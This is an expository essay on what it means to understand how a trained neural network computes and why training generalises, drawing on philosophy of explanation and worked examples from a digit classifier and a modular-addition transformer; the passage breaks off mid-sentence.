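# How a trained network computes and why training works: prediction as the test of understanding

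## What is left to understand when every weight is known?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. They are set by a training procedure, not a programmer. Training starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are mostly right. The people who build a network can print every weight and repeat any step of the arithmetic. But for large networks, they still mostly cannot explain how the weights produce the network's skill, and they have only partial explanations of why training produces a network that gives right answers on new inputs.

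Two kinds of explanation would fill these gaps. An *account of computation*, also called a mechanistic account, describes the steps by which one trained network turns inputs into outputs. An *account of training* explains why a training procedure produces networks with certain properties, such as success on new data.

### A network small enough to write out

A convenient example comes from *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. It is a program of 74 lines that learns to read single handwritten digits. The input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Thirty "hidden" units, called neurons, each multiply those 784 numbers by weights of their own, add up the results, add one more adjustable number (the bias, b), and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1:

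$$\text{output} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Ten output neurons, one per digit, then do the same with the thirty hidden values, and the digit whose neuron has the highest value is the network's answer. The network has 23,820 weights and 40 biases. People usually count the biases as weights too, for a total of 23,860.

Training needs examples with known answers, the training data. Here they come from MNIST, a public collection of digits written by census workers and high school students. It also needs a score for how wrong the network currently is, the loss:

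$$C = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_x \| y(x) - a \|^2$$

For each of the n training images x, y(x) is the desired output (a 1 in the right place, 0 in the other nine) and a is what the network really puts out. Gradient descent is the rule that brings the loss down. The program works out the gradient ∇C, which gives for every weight how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows, and moves all the weights a little the other way:

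$$w \rightarrow w - \eta \nabla C$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A small enough step changes the loss by about −η‖∇C‖², which is never positive, so the loss keeps falling. To save time, the program estimates each gradient from ten images, and it goes through the training images thirty times.

A low loss on the training images is worth little if the network fails on other images. A proper test uses held-out inputs, which were used neither to train the network nor to form the explanation being tested. MNIST has 10,000 test images, written by 250 people whose writing does not appear in the training data. After one pass through the training data, the network classified 9,129 of them correctly, and at its best 9,542. This was the best of three runs, which gave different results because they started from different random weights. Success on inputs the network was not trained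 on is called generalisation.

### Complexity, not secrecy

Calling a neural network a black box is fair for someone using a company's chatbot but misleading for its builder. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the four parts of the training procedure: an architecture (the layout of neurons and connections), data, a task in the form of a loss, and a learning rule with its starting values and step size. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is that the four parts interact in a tangled and very high-dimensional way.

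Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same puzzle for a network that has already been trained. They knew the weights and elementary operations of an image classifier or a Go-playing program, which in one sense gave them a complete description of it. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they understood how the processing worked. If asked how the network tells a cat from a dog, they could only point to the weights. Researchers have since traced parts of the computation in several language models, so some of this is out of date, but Simon and colleagues still called the general state of understanding "primitive" in 2026.

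A much worse digit classifier from the same textbook shows what is missing. It works out the average darkness of the training images for each digit, measures how dark a new image is, and picks the digit with the nearest average. It gets 2,225 of the 10,000 test images right. This description fully covers its computation, and anyone who has read it can tell that the program will mix up digits that take about the same amount of ink. The network gets more than four times as many images right, but we have no such description of it. We can always say correctly that it labelled an image a 3 because the output neuron for 3 had the highest value, but that answer doesn't help anyone.

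### What "why does it work?" can mean

Suppose the digit network gets a sloppy 3 and answers 3, and somebody asks why it works. They may want to know why *this image* got *this answer*: which strokes counted, what the hidden neurons responded to, and what would have changed the answer to 8. *Analyzing our neural network*, from the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, suggests investigating this by drawing a 3, slowly extending it into an 8, and watching which hidden neurons change as the answer flips. This kind of explanation describes the network's computation and holds for one particular set of weights.

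Someone who knows every weight may still want to know why the network came to contain a particular mechanism. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to a bar across the top of the image. It might have formed because bars help to separate 5s and 7s from the other digits, or through an accident of the starting weights. The finished weights alone may not show which, so the answer requires an account of training. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that research on the insides of networks mostly explains why a model gave some output and seldom why it developed the behaviour. They describe a case where this neglect misled people. Some networks contain neurons that respond to a single class of output, and these neurons seemed a promising way to explain how the networks work. Later work found that they damaged performance, and a study of training then explained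 their presence as a leftover from an early stage.

The question can also be asked about networks trained this way in general. Running the 74 lines again from other random values produces a different set of weights and a somewhat different score. Yet the procedure keeps producing networks that can read strangers' handwriting, even though it only lowers the loss on images whose labels it already has. Explaining why also requires an account of training, but one that applies across runs, and several rival theories of generalisation try to provide it.

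None of these answers implies the others. A perfect trace of how the network classified the sloppy 3 as a "3" would be the same whether the top-bar neuron was inevitable or arose by chance. A theorem about all runs of the program could be true without explaining any hidden neuron in any of them.

### Short recipe, long product

Lillicrap and Kording think that the way a network is built and trained is far easier to understand than the trained network itself. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code, which students can follow in an ordinary course, but the trained network has millions of weights. Knowing the architecture, loss and learning rule is also more useful, because someone can vary them to build networks for other problems, while the trained weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform. Lillicrap and Kording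 therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, since the finished wiring may be prohibitively hard to describe. They suspect that some skills have no short description at all.

The contrast is real, but the line count understates the recipe's length because it leaves out the data. The digit program trains on 50,000 images of 784 pixels each, about 39 million numbers, against 23,860 weights. With the data included, the recipe is over a thousand times longer than the weights it produces. Lillicrap and Kording accept that most of the information in a network comes from the world and that nobody can convey it compactly. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, reports their proposal with the same reservation about data sets. Lindsay also doubts that the weights have to stay so unwieldy, citing a finding that as many as 95% of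 a network's weights could be guessed from the remaining 5%. So the part of the recipe that people understand is short, but the data also helped determine the weights.

Knowing the training procedure is also not enough to predict its result. With a learning rate of 3.0, the digit program reaches about 95% accuracy. With a learning rate of 100, it gets 982 of the 10,000 test images right after thirty passes, which is no better than guessing. Nothing in the code indicates which value will work, and the textbook's method for finding a good one is to start with some value and adjust it.

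Training can work and still produce a surprising network. 3Blue1Brown's digit network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and 13,002 weights and biases. Its author chose this layout hoping that the first hidden layer would detect small edges and the second would combine them into loops and strokes. After training, the network classified about 96% of new images correctly, but the weights into the first hidden layer looked almost random, with some loose blobs and no clear edges. When given an image of random noise, the network confidently classified it as a 5. The training explains this confidence in hindsight, since every training image was a clean, centred digit and the loss never rewarded uncertainty, but very few people could have predicted the 5 from reading the code.

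This is one small network, inspected by eye, so it hardly shows that edge detectors never form. Lindsay notes that convolutional networks, whose architecture applies the same small filter at every place in the image, do tend to learn edge-like filters in their first layer. The difference hints that one can predict some things about training from the recipe, without looking at any trained weights. For example, nothing in the plain network's code uses the fact that some pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, before training and testing, should leave its expected performance unchanged.

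### Marr's three levels

Long before networks grew large, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing machine needs explaining at three levels, and used a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because, in shopping, buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine encodes numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits with carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level contributes something the other two do not. They emphasize the "why" at the computational level, which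 most commentators overlook and which requires facts about the machine's surroundings to answer.

For the digit network, the scheme's middle level, the algorithm, is missing. We know the implementation down to the last multiplication, and the task seems clear enough, which is to take in images and output digits. An account of computation would describe the algorithm the network uses to do this.

The fit is still imperfect, because "being a 3", unlike addition, has no exact definition that anyone could write down, only labelled examples. A trained network can therefore compute something other than what its makers intended, as happened when the network classified noise as a 5. Bechtel and Shagrir criticize Marr for a related assumption, that one can always tell from a system's surroundings which function it computes.

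Marr's levels also leave out where the mechanism came from. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio, who wrote the original 1977 paper with Marr, called the absence of learning from Marr's book "a surprising omission" and added two levels on top, learning and evolution. Poggio also printed colleagues' doubts about the proposal. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone would completely describe a system at a "learning" level, as one supposedly can at the others. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has three levels of its own. Nishihara's version seems better for neural networks. Training is then a second machine, with a goal (lower the loss), an algorithm (gradient descent) and an implementation (74 lines of code on a processor). All three are written down, but generalisation is still a puzzle because we also need the "why" that Bechtel and Shagrir insist on, which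 here means explaining why lowering the loss on 50,000 images makes a network suited to reading other people's handwriting.

### How an organ works and why it evolved

Biologists draw a distinction closer to the one between the two accounts, which goes back to Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). When a warbler sets off south in autumn, the proximate causes are the shortening days and falling temperature and their effect on the bird's physiology. The ultimate causes lie in the evolutionary history that gave warblers a physiology with that response. In an interview published by Web of Stories, Mayr said that a full explanation of any biological phenomenon requires both. The retrospective *Cause and effect in biology revisited* treats the compatibility of the two as central to his view. Similarly, an account of what the top-bar neuron does is compatible with an explanation of why gradient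 descent produced it. Biderman and colleagues use Mayr's vocabulary when they write that most work on mechanisms neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds.

The comparison is inexact in a few ways. Natural selection sorts a population over many generations, whereas gradient descent alters a single network by calculating which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. That resembles an animal learning at least as much as a species evolving, and development is one of the topics over which biologists now dispute Mayr's dichotomy. Mayr also said in the interview that inanimate matter has only one set of causes, but a trained network seems to be a counterexample, since it is inanimate and was shaped by its history. The most useful difference is that anyone with the data and enough computing power can train a network again with one thing changed, whereas nobody can replay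 the evolution of the warbler.

An account of how a network computes predicts what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried and what will happen when someone alters its internals. An account of training predicts how other training runs will turn out. Experimenters can check both kinds of prediction.

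## Does being able to predict something mean understanding it?

In the best-known modern theory of scientific explanation, the same argument serves both to explain an event and to predict it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass tube heats first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the column falls. Then the mercury heats up and expands much more than the glass, so the column rises.

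Hempel and Oppenheim divide this explanation into particular conditions, C (the tube is glass, there is mercury in it, the water is hot), and general laws, L (how glass and mercury expand, and how poorly glass conducts heat). Together these must logically entail a description of the event, E:

$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

The laws must be necessary for the derivation, and the premises must be testable by observation and true. These conditions don't depend on when someone produces the argument, so a person could use it to predict the dip before the thermometer goes into the water or to explain it afterwards. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, "a tyre burst" is an incomplete explanation of a car crash, because nobody could have predicted the crash from the burst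 tyre alone.

Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. Anyone with the digit network's weights can derive its answer to any image, before or after the program runs. The laws in the derivation would be the regularities that make a processor add and multiply correctly. So on Hempel and Oppenheim's view, this person comes very close to having an explanation of every answer, even though, as we saw, they may have no idea how the network recognizes a 3.

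### Storms, shadows and figs

Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, splits the symmetry thesis into two claims, that every explanation could have been a prediction and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. Most of the famous counterexamples are to the second claim.

Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. A sailor who sees the drop can deduce the storm from a law and a true condition, as the schema requires. But the drop doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could forecast the tides from their correlation with the position and phase of the moon, but they had no explanation for the tides until Newton supplied the causal connection.

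The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is harder to dismiss, because nothing is missing from the physics. A pole of height h stands on flat ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length s is

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}, \qquad \text{and equally} \qquad h = s\,\tan\theta$$

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. The same law lets us deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the reverse, and both deductions are valid. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow's length doesn't explain why whoever put up the pole chose that height.

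A deduction can also include a true condition that is irrelevant to the outcome. For example, John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills, and no man who takes such pills becomes pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. Salmon's remaining example contains no law. He eats several figs from one tree, finds them all tasteless, and warns a friend that the next will be tasteless too. This prediction is reasonable, and it closely resembles expecting a network to get 95% of new images right because it did so on the last batch.

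The claim that explanations could have been predictions has held up better, but chance events are a problem for it. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated. About 25% of those people get it, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't. Yet when a patient does develop paresis, the untreated syphilis explains it. Salmon notes that this counts only against a version of the thesis that includes statistical explanations, since in a deductive explanation the conclusion follows from the premises by definition. Statistical cases are important for accounts of training because training starts from random weights. If an account gives a 25% chance that a certain mechanism will form, the best prediction for any single run is that it won't, and the account can be tested only by measuring how often the mechanism forms over many runs.

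The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two ways philosophers can respond to such cases. They can keep the idea that an explanation shows an event was to be expected and add a further requirement, or they can conclude that Hempel was wrong about what explanations are for.

### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward proposes that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Shortening a flagpole shrinks its shadow, but lengthening the shadow, say by waiting until evening, doesn't change the pole. So facts about the pole let us answer such questions about the shadow, but not the other way around.

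The test depends on what counts as changing a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer as an example. To test whether the reading causes storms, an experimenter could set the dial by hand. But if the experimenter watches the air pressure and sets the dial low whenever the pressure is low, storms will still follow low readings. Setting the dial with a randomising device breaks this link. An intervention can also mislead by affecting the outcome through something other than the supposed cause. Patients given an ineffective drug, for example, might recover because being treated raised their hopes. A proper intervention on A to test whether it causes B is therefore "surgical", meaning that if B changes, it changes only by way of A.

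This definition already contains the idea of a cause, so it can't explain causation to someone who has no notion of it. According to the encyclopedia, this is true but the definition is still informative. It explains what experimenters are trying to achieve when they randomise. The theory also doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. Nobody can move the moon, but we can use Newton's theory, unlike the sailors' tables, to work out what the tides would do if the moon were closer.

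Explanation then comes in degrees. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, uses Woodward's idea to answer the objection that any model that predicts well does explain. He admits that historical examples won't refute someone who insists on this. He argues that a model that only summarises a phenomenon lets us answer a few "what if?" questions, whereas an explanation also lets us tell when the summary would stop holding, covers more situations and gives us more control.

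### Parts, activities and organisation

Biologists explain a great deal, though they seldom have laws like those of physics. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argue in *Thinking about Mechanisms* that they do this by describing mechanisms, defined as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The organisation matters too, because the cells must be close together and the steps must happen in order. If the mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next. The explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what activity an arrow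 stands for.

Researchers can hide such gaps from themselves with what Craver calls "filler terms", such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which often stand for some activity that nobody has specified. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, but researchers who forget that they are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding. All three words are common in writing about neural networks. For example, "This layer encodes the loops of the 8" could begin an account of the computation, but it leaves out how the layer encodes them and what later layers do with the result.

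A description of a mechanism can specify every step and still be wrong about the system. For example, we can say exactly how people multiply with a slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way in their heads. Craver would call a slide-rule account of mental multiplication a how-possibly model, meaning one that describes parts and activities that *could* produce the phenomenon. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. Comparing answers alone can't distinguish the two kinds of model, since the slide rule and the person both get 6 for 2 times 3.

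Scientists have distinguished prediction from explanation in their own work. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations, based on the squid's giant axon, for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. Researchers can use these equations to derive electrical features of many kinds of neurons in many species. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse. According to Craver, the explanation came gradually, as later researchers found out what the underlying parts were doing.

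Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the distinction to networks. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the values inside the network, layer by layer, over a specified range of inputs. Below, *faithfulness* without an adjective means this match of steps. The definition assumes that the network contains a definite set of steps to match, and it is disputed whether there is always one true account of that kind. Still, experimenters can use the definition to work out where in the network to look, which they cannot do by comparing outputs alone.

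### An explanation on paper and a person who grasps it

An explanation is a set of claims that can exist in a book nobody reads, but understanding requires a person who grasps the claims and can use them. A student who can recite the whole explanation of how a thermometer works may still understand little of it. For example, the student may be unable to say what happens when the thermometer is moved from hot water into ice. The mercury briefly rises, because the glass shrinks first.

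de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, make this ability the centre of their theory. For them a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, quotes a version of the criterion that speaks of "qualitatively characteristic consequences". A standard illustration is a gas in a sealed container. Someone who pictures the gas as a crowd of small flying particles can see that heating it makes the particles hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise, and can see this before writing down any equation.

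This criterion separates the two digit classifiers well. The program that compares average darkness is intelligible because anyone who knows its rule can foresee its typical mistakes, whereas the network's weights are not, since someone who has them can get an answer only by doing the calculation. The ability to foresee what the network will do without doing the calculation may be what Lillicrap and Kording felt was missing.

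Whether a theory is intelligible depends, for de Regt and Dieks, on the skills of the people using it, and can change over time. Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's mathematics but could not accept gravity acting across empty space as an explanation, while later physicists grew up with the idea and reasoned with it easily. More controversially, de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, so people can understand things through idealised or even fictional models. This fits how scientists talk, since engineers understand pipes very well while treating water as a continuous fluid. But it is hard to reconcile with Craver's demand for how-actually models. A simple false story about a network might let people predict most of its answers, and they would satisfy much of de Regt's condition while being wrong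 about every step. The story would be good enough for predicting those answers, but relying on it to alter part of the network would be dangerous because the results would surprise them.

On another view, set out in Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression*, understanding a subject means having a compact "representational kernel" and being able to use it to generate whatever information one needs about the subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a swinging pendulum. A table of its positions over an hour is long, but the equation of motion and the starting position fit on one line and are enough to reproduce the table. They also point out that compression can't be enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it better. Wilkenfeld's condition that the person can *use* the kernel rules out the zip file, because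 people can't read zip files. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that some skills have no short description, there may be no kernel for those skills, and on this view we could have a complete account of such a skill without much understanding of it.

### Forecasting what you have not seen

The argument so far has not depended on whether the data came before or after the theory, but most scientists think the order matters. They are more impressed when a theory predicts something new than when its author built it to fit known data, which philosophers call accommodation. It is not obvious why they should be, since the theory and the data are the same in either order.

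Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting, the mistake of fitting a theory to accidents in the data. Ten points on a graph, no two directly above each other, always lie on some polynomial curve of degree nine or less. If measurement errors scatter the points, this perfectly fitting curve usually forecasts an eleventh very badly. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Annie Accommodator has all the data and devises a theory that fits it. Penny Predictor devises a theory from part of the data and then forecasts the rest correctly. Unlike Annie's good fit, Penny's success is evidence against overfitting. But if we know that Annie's method guards against overfitting (by penalising complicated curves, for example), her theory may be just as trustworthy as Penny's, or more so, because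 she used more data. In their view, a successful forecast counts for more mainly when we are unsure how someone devised the theory.

That is the usual situation in research on networks. A researcher who tries twenty explanations of what a neuron does, and keeps the one that fits the examples, has accommodated those examples. Even a held-out test can involve accommodation. The digit network's quoted score was the best from several runs, so the choice of score depended partly on the test images. Choosing among so few runs can't have inflated the score much, but choosing among thousands might.

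For well over a thousand years, astronomers used Claudius Ptolemy's models, in which each planet rides on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle near the Earth. Ptolemy's models were fairly economical, although people often cite epicycles as the classic case of overfitting because enough circles can trace almost any repeating path. The models gave useful forecasts of where planets would appear long after his death, so he passed Penny's test. But he lacked a correct account of why the planets move. This didn't affect forecasts of their positions, but it did lead to a wrong prediction about how Venus looks. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus always stays between the Earth and the sun's orbit, so it should never look nearly full. In 1610, Galileo observed Venus through a telescope and saw it go through a complete set of phases, like the moon.

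In 1862 Charles Darwin described an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the bottom of a tube more than eleven inches long. He thought the flower's pollen would stick only to an insect that had to push its head hard against the opening to drink, and concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue ten or eleven inches long. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described the moth and named it *praedicta*. Darwin's prediction came from an idea about how the parts of the flower work. Records of earlier moths would not have led to it, since no known moth there had such a tongue.

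The moth supports Darwin's account of how the orchid gets pollinated, but it is much weaker evidence about why such an orchid exists. The Duke of Argyll, who opposed Darwin's theory, also believed that orchids and insects fit each other, but he credited a creator with the fit. One successful prediction can therefore support an account of how something works without settling how it came to exist.

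New forecasts can also come from a formula that explains nothing. In 1885 Johann Balmer found an equation for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off, with wavelengths in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

$$\lambda = 3645.6\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

For n = 3 this gives 6,562, the red line. Balmer fitted the formula to four lines, and it correctly predicted a fifth that he did not know about. Craver counts the formula among the models that predict without explaining. Physicists could not explain why hydrogen's lines fit it until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913.

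### Paying rent and having gears

Many people who work on AI met these ideas outside academic philosophy, in essays on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007) recommends asking what experiences each belief leads us to expect, and discarding beliefs that lead us to expect none. Someone who knows how fast things fall and drops a bowling ball from a 120-metre building expects a crash in about five seconds. A student who learns that a certain novelist is a "post-utopian" may expect only a good mark for repeating it.

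Requiring a belief to predict observations is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's condition that observation must be able to test an explanation. This requirement is good for ruling out empty beliefs, but it can't identify which beliefs explain anything. For example, the belief that a falling barometer signals a storm makes correct predictions, but it doesn't explain why storms happen.

In *Gears in Understanding* (2017), Valentine tries to say what understanding requires beyond prediction. The post's example is a row of meshed gears in a box, some of them hidden. Someone who can see how the gears connect can work out which way the last one turns when the first one does. If it turns the other way, they learn something about the hidden gears. Valentine suggests checking how much else one would learn from a failed prediction, how incoherent it would be for one part to be different while the model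 stayed true, and whether one could work out a forgotten part from the others. These are good tests of how tightly a model's parts constrain one another. They don't show which part explains which, though, because someone who forgot a flagpole's height could work it out from the shadow, even though the shadow doesn't explain the height.

John Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) compares learning how the parts of a system work with finding a rule that fits its behaviour. Learning the parts takes longer, and for a single problem the rule is often the better choice. But knowledge of the parts stays useful when conditions change, while the rule may have to be found again from scratch. This is roughly Craver's point about control, with the time needed to learn the parts taken into account. It also suggests that someone who will only ever need forecasts under familiar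 conditions may have no practical reason to learn how the parts work.

### Four things to predict about a network

When someone says that an account of a network "predicts", it matters a lot what it predicts. Suppose a researcher claims that the digit network tells an 8 from a 3 by detecting whether ink closes the loops on the left.

The easiest way to test a claim that a network tells 8s from 3s by their closed loops is to predict its answers on held-out inputs of the familiar kind, such as MNIST test images the researcher has not looked at. If the predictions are correct, including those of the network's mistakes, the researcher has probably not just overfitted the claim to a few examples. But closed loops take more ink, so in ordinary handwriting the amount of ink would often lead to the same predictions. The network might be relying on the ink, in which case the loops would predict its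 answers without causing them.

The researcher can tell the two explanations apart by drawing 3s with a thick pen and 8s with a thin one. This is a **distribution shift**, a difference between the kind of inputs used to build an account or a network and the kind it is later applied to. If the claim still predicts the answers, total ink is no longer a plausible rival. Other rivals may still be plausible, since a shift exposes only the shortcuts that it breaks. Craver describes experiments in which the primatologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut inside and a trap in the floor. Three of seven learned to push the peanut out safely, apparently by always inserting the stick at the end farther from it. When Povinelli turned the tube over, making the trap harmless, they kept doing this. Povinelli took this as a sign that they did not grasp how the trap worked. The evidence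 is weak, since the habit did them no harm, but it shows that a crude rule can survive a change of conditions.

Neither check examines the network's internals. That requires **interventions**, here meaning deliberate changes to a network's internal values or parts. If certain hidden neurons detect closed loops, then setting them to the values they have for an 8 while the network processes an image of a 3 should push the answer towards 8. A correct prediction is evidence that those neurons affect the answer as the account says. It doesn't show whether other neurons do the same job, or whether the change altered only what was intended or put the network into a state that no image would produce.

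All three concern one finished network, but an account of training has to predict the results of other training runs. The researcher might forecast that loop detectors will form from most random starting weights, or that they won't form if every 8 in the training data has a gap on the left. Correct forecasts would support the researcher's account of what training does, especially if the forecast about the changed data is correct. The researcher would still need to investigate separately how any one of those networks computes its answer. If the forecast is only of a score, an equation fitted to earlier runs may predict it as accurately as Balmer's formula predicted the fifth line of hydrogen, even if no one yet knows why the equation works.

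## What does a full account of a small network look like?

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining how a network computes in small networks that do arithmetic, where the task is exactly defined and they can try every input. The best-known example does modular addition, which means it adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

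In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained networks on this task with p = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The main network got only the training pairs right for thousands of passes through the data, then learned to answer nearly all the others too. An account of training would need to explain this delay.

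The network is a small transformer, the architecture that language models use. It has a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each possible input. An attention layer mixes the embeddings of a and b in proportions that depend on a and b. The network then has 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of what it receives and outputs that sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called ReLU, replaces the digit network's σ. The last weights turn the neurons' values into 113 scores, one for each possible answer c, and the network's answer is the c with the highest score.

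### Adding by going round a circle

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, the angle of a is 2πa/p. Adding the angles of a and b gives the position of a + b, and going past a full turn subtracts p. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each number sits k/p of a turn beyond the one before it, so the angle of a is w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p.

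According to Nanda and colleagues, the embedding first supplies the sine and cosine of these angles for both inputs. The attention layer and the neurons then multiply and combine them, following two identities from school trigonometry. With A for the angle of a and B for the angle of b, these are:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\,\cos B + \cos A\,\sin B$$

The last weights hold the sine and cosine of w_k c for every answer c. A weighted sum is therefore enough to produce cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The network adds these up over a few frequencies, each with its own strength α_k:

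$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. On the circle with k = 1, a sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and b at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and the second gives 0.78, and (0.62, 0.78) is exactly where the number 1 sits. The scores, with every α_k set to 1, are:

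| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one circle, the right answer scores highest at 1, but its neighbours are close behind at 0.62. Each further circle gives high scores to different wrong answers. With all three circles, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

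With p = 113, a single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. On the circle with k = 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, an answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4 in total, and the right answer would score 5.

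The multiplication is the least obvious step, since most of a network only adds. Attention can multiply because both the embeddings and the proportions in which it mixes them depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the network's four attention units do this, one for frequency 35 and one for 52, while the other two mainly make the embeddings larger. That leaves three frequencies for the ReLU neurons. Formulas containing the right products fit the values of most neurons well, but "multiply" is still one of Craver's filler terms for those frequencies, because the fit doesn't explain how a neuron that can only add and cut off at zero produces a product.

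### Checking it

Once the five frequencies are known, the formula predicts all 113³ scores, about 1.4 million, with only the five strengths α_k left to fit. After fitting, it explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

Nanda and colleagues also tried ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what happens. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, so guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. The main network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised it considerably, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used only three or four frequencies each, and mostly different ones. Removing those frequencies raised their losses from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which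 is worse than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered the losses to about 0.00000006.

The removal test is weaker than it looks because it changes only the final scores. If five waves make up 95% of the scores, deleting them would almost certainly ruin the answers, whatever steps produced the scores. A better test of the middle steps replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas fitted to them, each using a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

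Counting a *lower* loss as a success is also a little odd, because an account that matched the network perfectly would reproduce its small errors too. The improvement suggests that the leftover 5% of the scores contributes nothing useful, but the account doesn't describe what that 5% contains.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer on addition with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other's attention gave both inputs the same fixed weight, so it could only add their embeddings. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, but the one with fixed attention used a different algorithm.

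The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle:

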